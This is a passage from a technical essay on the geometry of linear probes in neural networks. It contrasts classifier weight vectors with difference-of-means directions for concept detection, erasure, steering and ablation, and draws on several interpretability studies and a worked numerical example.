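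With these axes, the second coordinate is a classical suppressor because it contains biology but no danger. If we rotate the coordinate system by 45 degrees, the same weight vector becomes (1.13, 0.28). Both weights are now positive, and both coordinates rise with danger. The scores haven't changed and biology still cancels, but neither coordinate is a classical suppressor any more.

The angle between the weight vector w and the difference of means δ doesn't depend on the axes. We can split w into a part along δ and a remainder u that is perpendicular to it:

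w = (w·δ / ‖δ‖²) δ + u

The two classes have the same average along u, so u can only help by cancelling noise in the rest of w. In the example, u is (0, −0.6) and makes up 26% of the squared length of w. In the probes that Mehrafarin and Konstas trained, the typical cosine between weights and pattern was so low that u makes up over 90%. Some of that may be overfitting rather than useful cancellation.

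### Truth probes and the difference of means

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes this problem in work on Llama 2 models, where probes were trained to tell true statements from false ones such as "The city of Baghdad is in China." In the paper's scenario, truth and another feature vary independently, but their directions aren't perpendicular. Logistic regression then fails to find the truth direction, even though nothing in the data is confounded. When a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression approaches the boundary with the widest gap between them, and that boundary tilts to reduce interference from the other feature.

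Their alternative, the mass-mean probe, uses the difference of means as its weight vector. For test data from the same source as the training data, they add a correction:

plain score = δ·x

corrected score = δ·Σ⁻¹x

The corrected version is linear discriminant analysis, an existing classifier. Marks and Tegmark also prove that logistic regression finds the same direction if the data are unlimited and normally distributed with the same covariance in both classes. Their method adds to this by keeping δ as a separate estimate of the direction in which the network represents truth.

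They used the plain mass-mean probe, whose weights are the difference of means, on data from other sources. The constructed example shows one reason why. If all new requests contained the same amount of biology, the tilted weights would have nothing to cancel and would only add noise. Their error rate would be 1.6%, compared with 0.6% for the difference of means. In the experiments, plain mass-mean probes transferred to new topics about as well as logistic regression on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, but less well on the 7-billion-parameter model.

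Using the difference of means, δ, does not prevent confounding. For statements that place a city in a country, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability the largest model assigns to the text, so δ picks up probability as well as truth. For the negated versions ("is not in"), the correlation is −0.63. If we train on both sets together, the two associations largely offset, so probability mostly drops out of δ. The remaining probability signal is a distractor that a fitted probe can cancel. Probes trained on both sets transferred better, mainly to other negated statements.

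Schouten and Bloem worked out the same geometry for contrast pairs, such as a statement and its negation. Ideally, the two members of a pair differ only in truth, so subtracting one activation vector from the other gives a vector along the truth direction. Adding them (after centring the data) leaves only what they have in common. A boundary midway between the members of every pair must contain all these sums, so the weight vector is perpendicular to them.

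In the constructed example without noise, a dangerous and a harmless request with the same amount of biology differ by (2, 0), and their sum lies along (0.6, 0.8). The weight vector perpendicular to that sum is (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees from the danger direction. With noise, the best tilt is 31 degrees, because tilting further would add more noise than the biology it removes.

According to Schouten and Bloem, the two directions coincide if truth is uncorrelated with other features, but this condition is more about geometry than statistics. In the constructed example, biology is statistically independent of danger, but the two directions differ because biology and danger overlap in activation space.

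They also found that probes can settle on directions along which activations hardly vary. Contrast-consistent search, which trains on unlabeled pairs, looks for a direction that gives the members of each pair opposite scores. A direction with little variation meets this requirement whether or not it has anything to do with truth, because the two scores in every pair add up to almost zero. With that requirement alone, the method's average accuracy on the city statements was 70%, but it rose to 99% when the method also rewarded confident scores.

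### Concept vectors in image models

Researchers who study image classifiers often represent a concept, such as a ruler in a medical photo, by the weights of a linear classifier trained on the network's activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose using the pattern instead, which for two classes is the difference of means. Their simulation has the same structure as the constructed example: a concept along the first axis, equal noise in both coordinates, and a distractor whose direction they rotate. They prove that the second weight, relative to the first, should be

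w₂ / w₁ = −sin τ · cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

where σ² is the noise variance and τ is the distractor's angle from the second axis. With sin τ = 0.6, cos τ = 0.8 and σ² = 0.16, this gives the −0.6 from before. If we vary the overlap between danger and biology and leave everything else unchanged, the results are:

| Cosine between the two concept directions | Tilt of the weight vector | Error rate, difference of means | Error rate, tilted weights |
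|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 15° | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 | 31° | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.9 | 48° | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 0° | 17.7% | 17.7% |

The tilt grows until the two directions are about 20 degrees apart, then shrinks to zero as they become parallel. At that point, no other direction contains biology, so the probe has nothing to subtract.

Pahde and colleagues then tested real image networks on concepts they controlled, such as a timestamp printed on photos of skin lesions. They defined the true direction for an image as its activations with the concept minus its activations without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three data sets, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were, while the weights separated the classes better. Defining the true direction as a difference of activations favors the pattern, but it is a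 reasonable definition of what the concept does to the network.

A common test of whether a network depends on a concept takes the dot product of the gradient of the network's output and the concept vector, so the result depends on which vector is used. Suppose the output in the constructed example depends only on the second coordinate, so its gradient is (0, 1). Danger has no effect on that coordinate, and the dot product with the difference of means is correctly zero. The dot product with the weight vector is −0.6, which would wrongly suggest that danger lowers the output. Pahde and colleagues show the same error in a simulation, where the sign of the result changed with the distractor's angle.

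Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks to ignore the timestamp by penalising dependence on its vector. In VGG16, the share of the network's evidence on the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% when the pattern was used as the vector, but only to between 54% and 60% when any of four kinds of classifier weights were used. In two other architectures, no vector changed this share much. They still recommend using the weights to decide whether an image contains a concept.

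Patterns can also mix concepts that occur together. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, computed patterns for 40 attributes in photos of celebrities. Beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, so their patterns point in similar directions, and adding the necktie vector to an image's internal representation can also add facial hair. To reduce this overlap, they added a penalty that pushes the vectors of different concepts towards being perpendicular. For most attributes, this hardly reduced how well the vectors separate the classes.

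If the overlap comes only from the choice of photos, the penalty removes an error. But if the network uses overlapping directions, the penalty can bring back the tilt that the pattern was meant to avoid. In the constructed example, turning the danger vector until it is perpendicular to the biology vector gives (0.8, −0.6), the noise-free weight vector.

### Are the directions reproducible?

Mehrafarin and Konstas recorded activations while two language models reasoned step by step. They inserted each recorded state into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the state by whether that answer was correct. They trained each probe to predict this label five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between those two weight vectors was 0.82 for one model and 0.84 for the other. For patterns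 and differences of means, the median was 0.99 in both models.

Any two versions of a probe share three quarters of their training questions, so the weights would probably agree less if the samples were separate. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) used separate samples in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They collected pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba, repeatedly split 15 topics into two halves, and computed a sentiment direction from each half in four language models. For English in the smallest Gemma 4 model, using the last token, the average cosine between directions from the two halves was 0.86 for differences of means and 0.52 for weight vectors.

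The difference of means was more reproducible in all 23 comparisons, but the 95% interval for its advantage included zero in six of them, five for Yoruba and one for Hausa. Said and colleagues had also chosen the layers where differences of means agreed best, and did not repeat the comparison on layers chosen for stable weights, so the size of the advantage may be exaggerated.

Even the difference of means was not always stable. For Yoruba, the average cosine on the last token was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the model, although probes at the same layers still predicted sentiment better than chance. Each half had about 30 pairs, far fewer than the number of coordinates, so many weight vectors can classify the training messages equally well. Unstable weights alone are therefore not evidence of suppression.

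A stable direction can also represent the wrong thing. In one model, averaging the activations over all tokens of the Yoruba messages gave a sentiment direction with an agreement of 0.94. But its cosine with a direction for message length was 0.997, so it measured length almost entirely. Said and colleagues excluded layers where this overlap was 0.15 or more.

### Erasing a concept

Amnesic probing removes the component of each activation vector along the probe's weights. If those weights aren't parallel to the concept's direction, part of the concept remains. In the constructed example, the class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Removing the component along (1, −0.6) changes them to (0.26, 0.44) and (−0.26, −0.44), and a new probe on the remaining activations classifies 68% of requests correctly. In a real network, other coordinates may also contain biology, and a new probe could use them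 to cancel the biology signal and be more accurate.

If we instead remove the component along the difference of means, only the second coordinate remains. Its average is the same in both classes, and a new probe does no better than chance.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the company Goodfire, give the general reason. Suppose we measure how much of a concept an activation vector h contains with a vector g, and subtract that amount along a direction d:

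h′ = h − (g·h) d,  with g·d = 1

The covariance of the new activations with the label y is then

Cov(h′, y) = Cov(h, y) − (g·Cov(h, y)) d

Since Cov(h, y) is the pattern up to scale, the right side can be zero only if d is proportional to the pattern. If it isn't zero, the class averages differ and a linear probe can use the difference. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that if the averages are equal, no linear classifier does better than one that ignores the activations. A nonlinear classifier might still succeed, for instance if one class varies more than the other.

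The filter can still be useful for measuring. The erasure method LEACE subtracts along the pattern, but uses the filter as g to determine how much to subtract. In the constructed example, it subtracts x₁ − 0.6x₂ from the first coordinate, which leaves 0.6x₂, the best estimate of that coordinate from the second. Projecting out the difference of means instead sets the first coordinate to zero, which also removes the information about biology it contained. After either method, a linear probe can no longer detect danger.

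### Penalising a direction between filter and pattern

Fel and colleagues place the filter and the difference of means on one continuous scale. For a unit vector v, let R² be the squared correlation between v·h and the concept, and V the variance of v·h. They choose the v that maximises

R² · V^γ

With γ = 0, the product depends only on the correlation, so the best v is the least-squares weight vector. With γ = 1, the product is proportional to the squared gap between the class means along v, so the best v is the difference of means. As γ grows, variance dominates and v turns towards the direction in which the activations vary most, regardless of the concept.

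They tested the scale on Waterbirds, a set of photos of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds. A classifier can learn to rely on the background instead of the bird, so they trained it with a penalty on using the background's direction. They report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier does worst.

At the filter end of the scale, worst-group accuracy was only about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. It rose quickly as γ increased, stayed high from about 1 to 2, and then fell. The difference of means is within that range, though the nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 points better at γ = 1.5. Fel and colleagues' explanation is that the filter relies on directions with little variation, so when those are penalized, the classifier can still use the directions in which the background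 varies strongly. These results come from one data set and a fixed network, but they agree with those of Pahde and colleagues on VGG16.

### Encoder and decoder directions in an SAE

Fel and colleagues also point out that an SAE has both a filter and a pattern for each latent. The encoder weights act as the filter because they compute the latent from the activations, and the decoder weights act as the pattern because they write the latent back into the activations. The two coincide only if the decoder directions of all latents are perpendicular, which is impossible when there are more latents than coordinates.

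A single latent can therefore contain suppression before anyone trains a probe on it. Its encoder may subtract an overlapping concept, just as the weights (1, −0.6) subtract biology. Fel and colleagues cite earlier evidence that encoder directions bend away from features that tend to occur with the latent, while decoder directions don't. They recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to specify what a network should not rely on.

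### Steering with a probe's direction

In steering, researchers add a vector to a network's activations to change its output. Marks and Tegmark did this while a model judged whether Spanish words had been translated correctly. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model judges false statements true as confidently as it does true statements, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on the city statements, the difference of means had an effect of 0.77 when turning false into true, and the logistic regression weights had an effect of 0.13. Across four training sets, two models and both directions of change, the difference of means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons.

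Part of this advantage may come from the size of the step. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it raises the average false statement's probe score to that of the average true statement. For the difference of means, that step is δ. For a weight vector w, it is the projection of δ onto w, so if the cosine between them is 0.3, the step is only 0.3 times as long as δ. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the weaker effect comes from the wrong direction and how much from a shorter step.

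Successfully steering a model with a direction doesn't establish what that direction represents. Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference-of-means vector from ordinary text that was neither true nor false, using examples with likely and unlikely last words. Steering with this vector scored 0.70 at making the 13-billion-parameter model treat false statements as true, although probes trained on the same text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. The vector may have worked because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the translation statements used to test steering.

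*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides a less clear case. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting developer and user instructions, such as to answer in JSON or in plain prose, and trained probes to predict which one it would follow. At their best layers, the difference of means reached 81% accuracy, logistic regression 92% and the covariance-corrected mass-mean probe 97%. Yet the difference of means was almost perpendicular to the corrected direction, with an average absolute cosine of 0.02. The correction used almost no penalty, so it could put large weights on directions with very little variance.

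Without steering, the model followed the developer in 13% of its coherent answers on four of the conflicts. Steering with the corrected direction raised this rate only to 16%, even though that direction separated the two outcomes best. This fits the idea that a good filter can be a poor direction for changing a network. But the most effective vector, which raised the rate to 53%, was an average of four logistic regression weight vectors, one for each conflict, which are also filters. Each of the four may tilt in its own way to cancel what is peculiar to its conflict, and averaging may remove much of that tilt.

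Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the plain difference of means, so their results don't show whether it would have done better. The difference of means was 81% accurate, barely above the 80% of a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the prompts and which side gave which instruction, so it may mostly reflect which conflicts the model tends to resolve in the developer's favour.

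### Predicting the effect of an ablation

Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how setting one SAE latent to zero changes a model's output. They used a linear probe that predicts the output from the latent's direction in the activations, and the gradient of the output on each prompt. Across four model-SAE pairs, covering GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91 to 97% of cases where zeroing the latent had an effect, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe.

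The gap between the two predictions provably has exactly three parts. The first arises when the output is a curved function of the activations, so that the slope across prompts differs from the average local slope. The second arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together from prompt to prompt. The third, called the omitted-variable term, comes from correlated features. It compares the probe's pattern, which includes everything that usually changes along with the latent, with the edit, which changes only what we choose to change.

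Suppose the model's output rises by 1 for each unit of the biology latent and falls by 0.3 for each unit of the hazard latent. Across prompts, each unit of hazard comes with 0.6 units of biology on average. A probe trained only on the hazard latent has a coefficient of −0.3 + 0.6 = 0.3. But if we raise the hazard latent by one unit and hold the biology latent fixed, the output falls by 0.3. Because the function is linear and the edit is the same on every prompt, the entire 0.6 difference between the probe's coefficient and the effect of the edit is the omitted-variable term.

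We can't attribute the 17 to 35% to correlated features alone. The ablations changed a latent at every token except the first, but the probe read only the last token. If a latent is inactive there, the probe predicts no change, which matches neither a positive nor a negative effect. This difference in tokens is also part of the omitted-variable term, and it probably helps explain why the rate is below one half.

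In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. One method ranks latents by their statistical relation to the output. Setting its top-ranked latent to zero hardly changes that probability, but setting the 23rd to zero raises it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after their main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

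Better statistics on the same activations would not show whether a network uses a concept. Guo and colleagues prove that two networks can give identical outputs on every observed prompt and still respond differently when an edit moves the activations in a direction in which they did not vary across those prompts. In their data, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay in such directions. The limit applies to patterns and differences of means as much as to probe weights. A probe's filter is better for detecting a concept, and its pattern is better for describing or erasing it, but only an intervention or a gradient can show whether the network uses the concept.
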